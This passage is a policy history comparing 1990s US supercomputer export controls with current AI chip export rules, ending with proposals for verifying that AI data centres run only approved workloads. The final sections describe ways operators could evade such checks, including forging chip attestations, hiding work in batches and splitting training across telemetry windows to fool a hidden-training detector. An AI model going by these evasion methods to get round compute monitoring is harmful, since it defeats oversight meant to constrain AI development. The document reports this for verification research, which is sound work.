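| 1 February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 civilian; 12,500 military from August 2000 | Continuing technological advance | 1,700 to 3,400 |
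| 30 August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 for civilian and military buyers | Eight-processor computers of 26,000 expected in early 2001 | 3,000 to 4,000 |
| 10 January 2001 | None (merged into Tier 1) | 85,000 | Wide availability, including clusters of personal computers | 6,100 |
| 2 January 2002 | None | 190,000 from March 2002 | Rapid technological advance | 6,500 (a server chip) |

The first increase followed months of lobbying. According to the Arms Control Association, the administration had delayed it to avoid partisan attacks, and it came little more than a month after the Cox report. By then Republican leaders, including the presidential candidate George W. Bush, were also pressing for relief for the computer industry. So was Christopher Cox, whose committee had strongly criticized computer sales to China.

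Officials told GAO they had based the 12,300 MTOPS limit on an eight-processor computer using an Intel chip due in mid-2000. Intel estimated that the chip would be rated at 1,750 MTOPS. Its estimates fit the CTP formula if each chip counts as two computing elements of 1,000 MTOPS sharing memory, with every element after the first counted at 0.75. Eight chips have 16 elements, so the rating is 1,000 + 15 × 750 = 12,250 MTOPS. Four chips give 1,000 + 7 × 750 = 6,250, just under the new military limit of 6,500, so both limits were the ratings of particular products, rounded up.

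In *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), the Bureau of Export Administration promised another review in six months, which it expected to result in a Tier 2 limit of 32,000 to 36,000 MTOPS. Its *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) set the limit at 33,000 MTOPS.

The third increase, published in the Federal Register (2000) that October, ended the distinction between civilian and military buyers in Tier 3 for computers within the limit. That distinction had caused the 1997 disputes over Chelyabinsk-70 and Changsha. A Chinese army institute could now buy a 28,000 MTOPS computer without a licence. Buyers involved in nuclear, chemical, biological or missile work still needed one.

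Clusters became an official reason for raising the limit in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001). Officials had discussed clusters in both of the previous year's reports to Congress but had not used them to set the limits. The new limit was 85,000 MTOPS, somewhat above the 70,000 that GAO had publicised three weeks earlier. The rule does not mention GAO's figure, so any connection between the two is a guess.

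The fifth increase was the first under President Bush. The White House said it would "promote national security" and ease regulatory burdens, according to *Bush Administration Relaxes Computer Export Controls* in Disarmament Diplomacy. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite reports of a more specific cause, Intel's new Itanium chip. Each chip was rated at 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular type of server with 32 Itanium chips reached 190,000 MTOPS.

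Until 2000, the limits kept pace with desktop computers. The civilian limit was about nine times the rating of a Pentium III desktop in July 1999, and seven to nine times the rating of the fastest mass-market processor in August 2000. By 2002 it was 29 times the rating of a single Itanium. Between the first and last increases, the limit rose more than fifteenfold, while common chips became about five times as fast. Officials had moved from counting eight processors in a machine to counting 32.

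By 2004, new desktop computers ran at up to 12,000 MTOPS, almost the speed at which a Chinese university had needed a licence five years earlier.

#### What happened to the notices and visits

The increases also undid much of what Congress had created in 1997. In October 1999 Congress let the threshold for inspection visits rise with the threshold for advance notice, which removed the fixed 2,000 MTOPS figure that the Commerce Department had complained about. A year later it cut the waiting period for changes to the notice threshold to 60 days.

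In March 2001 the notice threshold reached 85,000 MTOPS, the same as the licensing limit. Every computer above the threshold then needed a licence, so the notice requirement remained in law but no longer applied to any sales.

### Whether foreign suppliers were the reason

Computer companies argued that foreign manufacturers could exceed the American limits by putting several processors in one machine. GAO had found little support for this claim in September 1998. American exporters reported no Tier 3 sales lost to foreign companies. Their overseas subsidiaries, which had to follow American rules, competed mainly with one another. One German company had sold a few machines above 2,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 countries, and a British company had never sold one outside the European Union.

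The Export Administration Act defined foreign availability as the unrestricted supply of goods comparable in quantity and quality from outside the United States. By that definition, GAO was right that Tier 3 countries could not get such computers elsewhere. But the definition covered finished machines, and a buyer building a cluster from American chips didn't need a foreign supplier. China's Galaxy and Dawning computers used American technology, and India's Param used American microprocessors.

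The Defense Department likewise told GAO in 1999 that the growing supply came from American manufacturers and their partners abroad. GAO agreed and concluded that foreign suppliers had not been a critical factor in the July decision. The United States was restricting assembled computers while allowing its companies to sell most of the parts.

### What GAO found in the President's reports

GAO found that the July 1999 report covered foreign availability and military uses but omitted the assessment of national security effects that the 1997 law also required. Officials had written instead about the economic importance of the computer industry.

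The Commerce and Defense departments replied that keeping the American computer industry ahead was the most serious national security issue, because American forces depended on the industry and it needed worldwide sales to keep its lead. GAO accepted that this mattered but pointed out that the law required a different assessment. GAO also found no evidence that licensing was a significant burden, since only 6 per cent of American high-performance computer exports between January 1996 and September 1997 had gone to Tier 3.

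GAO had more doubts about the claim that computers below the new limits were uncontrollable, because officials had not defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". Eight-processor Intel machines had reached the market only that summer. The Defense Department said such systems would sell in the millions, but an industry forecast the department itself had used projected sales in 2000 of fewer than 200,000 eight-processor machines and about 550,000 four-processor ones. Customers also had to go back to the manufacturer to add a Pentium III processor to an eight-processor machine, because the manufacturer had to modify the chip first. When GAO asked the Commerce Department to define the terms, the department replied that they required judgement and that it would explore whether defining them would be useful.

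GAO's evidence suggests that officials could have controlled eight-processor servers for a while longer. This might not have achieved much, because a buyer who was denied a server could still network eight desktops together.

#### The December 2000 report

GAO went further the following year and called the whole system ineffective. Officials had told Congress in February and August 2000 that clusters were cheap and widespread, but had not said that clusters could already exceed the new limits. In GAO's view, admitting this would have shown that the controls had failed.

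The President's August report also covered only a small part of the military uses. The 1998 Stanford study listed 172 military applications run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 ran on computers between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range the administration was about to free for civilian buyers. GAO counted 22 applications in the August report. The Defense Department agency responsible for that part of the report had drawn on three of the study's ten categories, and told GAO it lacked the resources to do its own review.

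The President's reports also claimed that most Tier 2 and Tier 3 countries were unlikely to divert computers to military work and use them effectively. Defense officials cited the Stanford study as the basis for this claim, although its authors had complained that they lacked the information to judge the risk.

GAO recommended that the Commerce Department convene a panel of experts to compare ways of fixing the controls, and that the Defense Department work out what countermeasures it needed against foreign militaries' use of computers, including those sold without a licence. The Energy Department supported the panel. Commerce and Defense accepted most of GAO's findings about clusters and MTOPS but said they were already studying the matter. GAO asked for documents about those studies but received none.

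### Why each review chased the market

By July 1999 the upper of the Stanford team's two bounds, the one based on military needs, had disappeared. Officials told Congress that computers of every speed had significant military uses. That left only the lower bound, the speed of machines too common to control, which chip manufacturers determined.

Each review therefore began with the manufacturers' plans. Officials asked which processors would be in mass production within about six months, worked out the rating of a computer containing several of them, and put the limit slightly above it. The next generation of chips arrived at about the time of the next review, and the 180-day waiting period for the notice threshold lengthened the lag. In October 1999 two new processors, AMD's Athlon at 2,130 MTOPS and Motorola's G4 at 2,469, exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS limit that still applied to military buyers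 in Tier 3, so a desktop computer with one such chip legally counted as a high-performance computer.

One option was to index the limits so they would rise automatically. John Podesta, the White House chief of staff, wanted controls that reflected "the practical impossibility" of controlling chips sold in the hundreds of thousands every month. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, said his department had rejected automatic indexing.

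Analysts at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, proposed that every six months officials identify the American processors that had entered mass production and set the licensing limit at a multiple of their speed. A company would also have to sell perhaps 100 or 500 of a new computer at home before exporting it to Tier 2 or Tier 3 without a licence. One official objected that this had nothing to do with national security. Other experts proposed requiring licences only for computers powerful enough to enter the Top 500, a ranking of the world's fastest installed machines that the universities of Tennessee and Mannheim updated twice a year. Supporters liked that the ranking used a public, testable benchmark. Both proposals would have saved officials some embarrassment, but the limit would still have followed the market.

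#### Controlling something else

GAO collected several ideas for moving the controls away from a computer's speed. None had been through a full assessment, and most did nothing about clusters:

- **Networking equipment.** The government could restrict the switches and interface cards that join computers. Manufacturers around the world already made them, so this would have worked only if all the supplying countries had agreed to enforce it.
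- **Software.** The Defense Department had begun studying military programs that would run only on authorised machines, or destroy themselves if someone tampered with them. Some commercial programs already needed a new key from the seller every year. Most officials and companies thought that secrecy rules and commercial interest already protected the software worth controlling, and that nobody could control the rest.
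- **Remote monitoring.** The exporter could attach a device to the computer that reported to the United States. Laboratory and Energy Department officials said that buyers might object on privacy grounds or tamper with it, and that even a working device could not distinguish one application from another.
- **Higher limits.** The government could simply set the limits at the level clusters had reached, 50,000 to 70,000 MTOPS. Livermore's analysts thought this would at least acknowledge the true state of affairs.

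The government came closest to the last of these in January 2001.

### The 2001 commission and its opponents

GAO still hoped for a better control. The commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), which reported in May 2001, did not, because it had rejected every other parameter along with MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite two of the reasons from its report. One was that ordinary computers were enough to design a nuclear weapon. The other was that, although battlefield management favoured a large computer that could take in data from many sources at once, programmers could write much of the software for it on clusters and soldiers could run it on laptops.

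President Clinton had taken a similar position in January, during his last days in office. He supported ending the controls on high-performance computers because they lacked a meaningful standard, but the 1997 law required him to keep them. He recommended that the next administration seek to repeal the law, but the House refused to repeal it in 2003.

The Commerce Department had cited the CSIS commission's work as a reason not to convene GAO's panel. GAO answered that the commission's task was to design a new international agreement on militarily useful goods. The commission was not comparing the cost and feasibility of different controls, so its verdict on MTOPS did not answer GAO's question.

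Supporters of the controls had several replies. Officials in the Defense Department's computing programme argued that traditional supercomputers still had capabilities the United States should deny to countries of concern. Stephen Bryen warned that fast computers could help China's warhead designers. Many members of Congress objected that the executive branch kept raising the limits without explaining the effect on national security.

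The first reply is the strongest, and the commission's argument does not fully answer it. Clusters could not replace every kind of supercomputer, and controls could still deny buyers the rare machines that depended on their makers. But this supports only a narrow control on unusual hardware, not a limit that also covered servers made from ordinary chips. MTOPS did not distinguish between the two, which the 2006 metric was intended to do. The congressional complaint was also fair, though a proper assessment would not have made the parts of a cluster harder to buy.

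### How a higher threshold ended old promises

Each increase could also release computers already abroad from licence conditions, under a rule that the Bureau of Export Administration introduced in February 1994. Under section 772.1(h) of the bureau's regulations, once a general licence covered a machine, exporters and foreign buyers were "no longer bound" by any condition that such a licence would not have imposed.

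After the release, the buyer still had to follow the rules on re-export and the general prohibitions attached to general licences. But most of a safeguard plan consisted of conditions that no general licence contained, such as usage logs, limits on processor time, outside audits and inspections.

The March 1996 rewrite of the Export Administration Regulations kept the principle. It is now in section 750.7(i), which refers to licence exceptions instead of general licences and also covers items that no longer need a licence at all.

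Rising thresholds could soon free a buyer from a safeguard plan. The fastest computer the government approved for China between November 1997 and August 1999 was rated at 24,750 MTOPS. If the exporter shipped it under a safeguard plan, the buyer's obligations would have lapsed one to three years after approval, when the limit rose to 28,000 in the autumn of 2000. The fastest computer approved for any Tier 3 country in the same period, a 28,980 MTOPS machine for Saudi Arabia, was slightly above the new limit, so its buyer would have had to wait until January 2001.

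The exception did not cover buyers engaged in nuclear, chemical, biological or missile work, and it still barred nationals of Tier 4 countries from using the computers.

There is a reasonable case for the rule, because once an institute in Beijing could buy a 24,750 MTOPS computer without signing anything, it made little sense to hold a nearby institute to a plan for an identical machine. But officials had raised the limit because of the market, without looking again at the individual buyers. The same problem had helped Israel's closed military site obtain its Cray.

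The lapse also reduced what inspectors could learn. A buyer released from a plan no longer had to keep logs or admit visitors, so inspectors could no longer count on seeing records of any later misuse. In January 2002 Michael Garcia, the assistant secretary of commerce for export enforcement, testified that about 700 inspections were still outstanding. Some were for computers no longer advanced enough to be controlled, but the Chinese authorities had also denied access to advanced computers with potential military uses.

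## What AI chip export rules have kept and changed

American officials relaxed the controls on fast computers partly because buyers could build clusters from ordinary processors. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began controlling processors closely again, this time the specialised chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. Like the supercomputer rules, the chip rules use a calculated speed, sort countries into groups and impose conditions on buyers. By late 2026 they also covered chips already abroad and companies that only rent them.

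### Total processing performance

The speed figure for AI chips is total processing performance (TPP), which the regulations define as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, so the formula counts it as two operations. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network takes this form. The 1990s rules called bit length "word length." If a chip handles several lengths, the exporter uses whichever gives the highest TPP.

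A chip that performs 500 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 2 × 500 × 16 = 16,000. Many chips run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which leaves their TPP unchanged, since 2 × 1,000 × 8 is also 16,000. Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), the formula of the 1990s, weighted a 16-bit operation at 0.5 and an 8-bit one at 0.42, so the same chip would have scored about two-thirds higher on 8-bit numbers. Adjusted Peak Performance, which replaced CTP in 2006, avoided this inflation by counting only 64-bit arithmetic, so it misses most of what an AI chip does.

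Since 2023 BIS has also used performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. It catches small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine.

Total processing performance (TPP) is still a theoretical peak, and it ignores memory. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates 12 million TPP with about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 750 of its H200s, although the H200 has considerably faster memory. BIS partly corrected this in January 2026, when it eased its policy on sales to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. In 2000, Defense Department computing staff had proposed measuring memory traffic, but the bureau rejected the idea.

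The way officials choose a limit has changed less. AMD's MI325X, one of two chips that the rule gives as examples, has a published TPP of about 20,900. The 21,000 limit therefore looks like one product's rating rounded up, as the 12,300 MTOPS limit was in 1999. The consequences are milder than in 1999 because a chip below the limit still needs a licence, though officials don't presume that they will refuse the application.

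The January rule also requires that the chip already be on sale in the United States, and it caps total shipments to China at half of what American customers have received, measured in TPP. Analysts at Sandia suggested a similar test based on domestic sales in 2000, but one official objected that it had nothing to do with national security. BIS now says the test serves national security by keeping China's computing capacity from exceeding America's.

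### Countries and parent companies

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, was the closest successor to the four Computer Tiers of 1996. It sorted countries into three groups. The United States' 18 closest partners could import chips with few limits, while countries under an American arms embargo faced almost certain refusal. Every other country received an allocation, which covered 2025 to 2027 according to PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*. For most of these countries, the allocation was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s.

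The 1996 tiers limited the speed of each machine but not the number of machines. The 2025 rule addressed this weakness, which clusters had exposed, by counting a country's total computing power, so that many modest chips would use up an allocation just as a few fast ones would. It is unknown how well this would have worked, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally withdrew it only in November 2026, noting that it "has never been enforced".

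The replacement rule returns to the ordinary Country Groups in the export regulations. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it restores licence requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which cover national security concerns, missile concerns and arms embargoes. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. In those five countries, buyers with American headquarters are exempt, subject to monthly reports. Officials in 1996 judged countries mainly by their governments' conduct and relations with Washington, whereas this list reflects where chips seem to be diverted.

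The restrictions now depend on where a company is headquartered as well as where the chip goes. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt faces much the same restrictions as its parent in Shanghai. BIS also treats Hong Kong as part of China and applies the same policy to Macau. In 1997 a Sun server reached a military institute in Changsha through Hong Kong. That route is now closed, although a buyer can still hide who owns a company.

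### Conditions on the buyer

In the 1990s officials negotiated safeguards for one sale at a time. Under the Data Center Validated End-User programme, which BIS created in 2024, an operator applied once for each site, officials reviewed its security and customers, and suppliers could then ship chips there without a separate licence for each order. This gave the government leverage that safeguard plans had lacked, because a data centre that needed new chips every year could lose its next delivery if it broke its promises, while a weather centre had risked mainly its supply of spare parts. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the November rule ended the programme along with the country tiers.

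The January 2026 rule comes closest to a safeguard plan for Chinese buyers. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued, in a statement from BIS, that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology industry. Those conditions are very different from the 36 that officials could impose in 1996:

| Subject | Full list of 1996 | January 2026 rule for China |
|---|---|---|
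| Who makes the promises | Buyer, with a certificate from its government | Exporter, using information from the buyer |
| Speed rating | Exporter's calculation | Independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment |
| Quantity | Monthly limit on processor time | Limit on the total TPP sent to China |
| Permitted work | Activities named on the licence | Anything except military, military-intelligence and weapons work |
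| Remote users | Generally none outside the site | Allowed after screening, with a list of those linked to eight destinations |
| Logs and outside audits | Daily logs and quarterly audits | None specified |
| Inspection | At least once a year | No set visits; BIS checks the exporter's statements by methods it chooses |

Testing by an outside laboratory is an improvement on the 1990s, when exporters rated their own products. The laboratory cannot have a financial interest in the sale beyond its fee, and it must confirm that the chip's total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth and speed of links to other chips do not exceed the figures in the application.

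Another condition concerns model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on other hardware. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will pass weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission. The standard safeguard plan of the 2000s restricted who could run programs but not who could read the results. For an AI company, the trained model is worth more than the computing time, so the new condition closes a gap, at least in the text of the rules.

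The conditions that the chip rules dropped matter more than those they kept. India's weather centre could turn away aircraft engineers because its licence named weather as the permitted use. A Chinese internet company with an H200 licence may train almost anything, and the rule does not require it to keep records that would show an inspector what it trained. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran's 2026 memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the terms will be hard to audit in China, where owners can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide the real user. American officials faced a similar problem in 1997, when China kept them from visiting its computers.

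*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. A *New York Times* investigation found that some of the roughly two dozen approved companies had ties to blacklisted firms or military suppliers. In the 1990s, critics blamed such mistakes on exporters who knew too little about their customers, but here officials had the license applications to review. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China, so the conditions on the approvals remain untested.

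### Renting chips in another country

Safeguard plans of the 1990s generally kept remote users off the supercomputer. AI companies now routinely rent chips in someone else's data centre. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

In October 2023 BIS restricted chip exports to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that BIS did not then clarify whether the rule covered renting. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips appeared free to rent them nearby, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers.

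Under the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company from China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that capacity counts across "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads. Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H200s at each of two German sites. At about 16,000 TPP a chip, each site provides 6.4 million. If the sites are linked, the total is 12.8 million and the supplier needs a licence.

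The 1990s formula did not combine computers on an ordinary network. The new rule adds all linked chips together and gives no discount for slow connections, which is the clearest repair of a 1990s fault in the AI rules. But because it counts only linked chips, a company that rents 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators stays below the limit at every one. Tang and Tran report that specialists worried about such splitting months before the rule appeared. If a developer can divide its work among ten clusters, they noted, the threshold may have to be ten times lower to catch it, which would bring many more universities and small companies under scrutiny.

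Exporters also now find it harder to claim ignorance. In the 1990s, some computer companies sold through dealers and never learned who the final customer was. Now the supplier must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership, and Katten advises that a supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use if its customer withholds this information.

Duties can also begin years after delivery, since a foreign operator needs permission to start renting covered chips to a Chinese company above the limit. Under the 1990s rules, duties could end after delivery if a rise in the threshold freed an installed computer from its safeguard plan. That provision is still in the regulations, and it could also release AI chips from licence conditions if a future threshold rises past them.

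BIS may have to defend its authority for the rule. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export law to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the power. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. The bureau now maintains that renting chip access to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, which is difficult to reconcile with its earlier advice. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

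### Checking where a chip is

In the first year of the 1997 inspection law, American officials visited only about a quarter of the computers the law required them to inspect, although the machines were large and easy to identify. The 880,000 chips approved for China would fill 110,000 servers at eight chips each, and smugglers can move a server in a van. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

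One proposal is to have the chip help establish its own location. A trusted server sends it a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it could have produced. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Using several servers in different places narrows the area. Network delays make a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make it look closer unless somebody has copied its secret key.

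The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require some form of location check on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), requires a "chip security mechanism" within a year and lets Commerce choose the kind, which could be a signal from the chip or a periodic on-site audit. This fits both the sponsors' description of the bill as a location-verification law and the report in ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) that it does not force companies to build in tracking or a remote shut-off.

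Rehman, a lay reader of the bill, objects that "periodic" visits are not random, so a buyer could move chips before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound, and the 1996 safeguard list had already addressed it by requiring inspections at short notice.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, replied that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him that chip tracking was feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the company put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation. But Nvidia had already developed software that indicates which country a chip is operating in, so a rough check is evidently feasible on some chips. In February the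 software seemed to work only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, not on the H200.

Tang and Tran put the precision of early location-check prototypes at a few hundred miles. That might have been enough to show that the Changsha server was not in its Hong Kong warehouse, but it would not distinguish an army institute from the civilian university across the road. For an H200 sold legally to a company in Beijing, confirming that the chip is in China reveals almost nothing. Location checks are best suited to chips that should never have reached China. They do not show what a computer in the right place is doing, which GAO's experts found hardest to establish in 1998.

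#### The bills in Congress

As in 1997, members of Congress who distrusted the administration's licensing turned to the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version contained three chip bills:

- **The Chip Security Act**, on diversion and location.
- **The AI Overwatch Act**, which Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) describes as setting one performance threshold for requiring a licence and a higher one for banning sales to countries of concern. Congress could also block individual licences. The House committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January.
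- **The MATCH Act**, which would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

On 2 December 2026 negotiators were still working on the defence bill, and none of the three proposals had become law. Lau and colleagues report that a revised AI Overwatch Act would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced American chips or using them remotely. A permanent ban could become as outdated as the fixed inspection threshold of 1997 unless officials can redefine "most advanced" as chips improve.

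The Senate had separately passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the bill would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. This addresses a weakness that inspections could not fix. In the 1990s, employees who knew about a false address or an altered letter had little to gain by reporting it.

### Whether the 1990s precedent applies

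James Lewis, writing for the policy institute CEPA, cites the MTOPS threshold as evidence that chip controls fail. He argues that buyers got around it by combining slower chips, and that officials had to keep raising it as technology improved. He also says the controls encouraged China to build its own chip industry, and he expects the same result now.

GAO's reports from 1999 and 2000 support his first two points. The third is harder to establish, because the Chinese and Indian supercomputers of the 1990s depended on American components, and cheap processors would have attracted their designers anyway. Combining slower chips is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because it worked in 1999 when exporters could sell the chips almost freely, and the AI rules control the chips themselves.

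Supporters of the present controls argue that China's dependence on foreign chips and tools gives Washington and its allies real power, because a few companies now dominate supply. In 1999 Intel, AMD and Motorola were all selling fast processors to a mass market. Today Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC manufactures nearly all of them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Observers have reported equipment shortages and poor yields at Chinese chipmakers. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom, sets out the supporters' argument before disputing it.

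*Hard Then, Harder Now* accepts that the semiconductor industry is about as favourable a case as export controls could have, but objects that controls run into problems over time. CoCom's list kept growing, which weakened enforcement, and goods still reached the Soviet Union through smuggling and third countries. The study attributes the Soviet lag mainly to an economy that could not make good use of the technology it obtained, and argues that China's economy can. It also cites a 1978 estimate by the Pentagon official in charge of export controls that restrictions on Soviet electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the goal was to delay the Soviet Union or to deny it the technology.

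Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes that access to scarce chips gives a lasting advantage, since developers can get more from the same hardware with better algorithms. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a strong model at low cost. But a House committee concluded that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips. If that is right, DeepSeek is better evidence that companies can get around the controls than that chips no longer matter.

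How long the difference lasts also depends on Chinese production. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman who opposes the new bills, reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. He blames American controls for the growth. In February, Tang and Tran had cited an estimate that Chinese companies could buy just under a million H200s under the January rule, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make all year. Either those factories have produced far more than expected, or many of Huawei's chips perform well below the H200, and shipment figures alone are not enough to tell which.

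It is also doubtful that American export rules are to blame for China's drive to build its own chip industry. Beijing reportedly made some companies buy Chinese chips as a condition of importing American ones, and it kept promoting its own industry after Washington offered the H200. Looser American rules might have slowed Huawei's sales, but they would probably not have ended that drive.

Controls on chipmaking tools may stay effective for longer, because few companies can build the machines. American companies are strong in this field, but Washington also needs the cooperation of the Netherlands, home of ASML, and Japan, home of Tokyo Electron. In 1993 it had to accept a lower supercomputer threshold than it wanted because Japan would not go higher. The MATCH Act would have Washington press several governments at once to make their companies give up sales in China. Those sales matter more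 to the companies than computer exports to Russia or India ever did to Cray.

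## Restricting an AI data centre to permitted uses

Two governments might agree that a data centre may run finished AI models but not train new ones, with one government controlling the site and the other sending inspectors. American officials had a similar problem with exported supercomputers in the 1990s, and most of the clauses they put into safeguard plans have a counterpart for AI chips.

Inference means running a finished model. The chips take in text, broken into short pieces called tokens, and pass it through the model's weights to produce an answer. Training starts with the same calculation, called the forward pass. It adds a backward pass, in which the chips work out how to adjust each weight to reduce the model's errors, and an optimiser update, in which they make the adjustments. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a token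 takes about three times as much as reading it. When many servers train one model, they also have to exchange results at every step, while servers that each run their own copy of a finished model exchange almost nothing.

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips log their activity so that inspectors could check it later. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggested that cloud companies could spot large training runs from their existing billing data, such as how many chips a customer used and for how long. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) said it was still an unsolved problem to recognise a workload that the customer tries to disguise. Most systematic tests against disguised training date from 2026.

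### Approved uses and certified programs

For an AI site, an approved-uses clause would naturally be a list of models. The most complete design is *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours international limits on AI development. Under the overview's sample rules, an operator would need approval for every model it ran, including any used only by its own staff. A separate list would ban certain uses, such as covert influence campaigns, fraud, and helping unapproved users with chemical, biological or nuclear work.

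Inspectors could use digital fingerprints to enforce the list of approved models. A fingerprint is a short number that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, but nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the weights. The developer deposits the fingerprint of an approved model, and inspectors compare it with that of the model on the chips. Fingerprints can't enforce the list of banned uses, because the model file is the same whether a user asks for a recipe or a forged letter.

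In 1996, people certified a program by examining it before it ran at full power. Modern chips can do part of this automatically. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes two existing tools. With attestation, a chip proves to an outsider that it is genuine and has the latest security updates. With confidential computing, a chip runs a program in a sealed area and lets the outsider check which code is running there. Inspectors could approve one inference program and require every chip to confirm that it is running that program.

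An operator could defeat this check if it found a way to forge the chips' confirmations, and having the chips in its own building gives it physical access to try. Even genuine confirmations would leave some room for cheating. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, a 2026 conference paper, warns of unreported changes to inference software and of work hidden in batches. Servers normally process many requests together, so an operator could hide extra ones among the customers' requests.

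Inspectors could also check whether a model's weights are changing, since training changes them and inference doesn't. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rated the feasibility of this as medium and estimated that it would take less than three years to develop. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggested checking that most of a cluster's memory holds known data, such as approved weights or random filler. This would leave little room for a hidden training run, which needs memory for its own weights and adjustments.

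### Job profiles

AI researchers have tried several versions of the job profiles that the 1996 rules prescribed for spotting a substituted program.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They used 1,404 runs across nine chip models, then spent five rounds devising ways to evade the classifier and retraining it on the results. In the last round, the evader could study the classifier. One trick was to place four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second measuring periods, so that neither period looked like training. When tested on disguises of this kind that it had not been trained on, the classifier detected between 43 and 87 per cent. The method also depends on accurate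 readings, which an operator who controls the software can falsify, so Rahman and Tajdari made tamper-resistant hardware a condition of their result.

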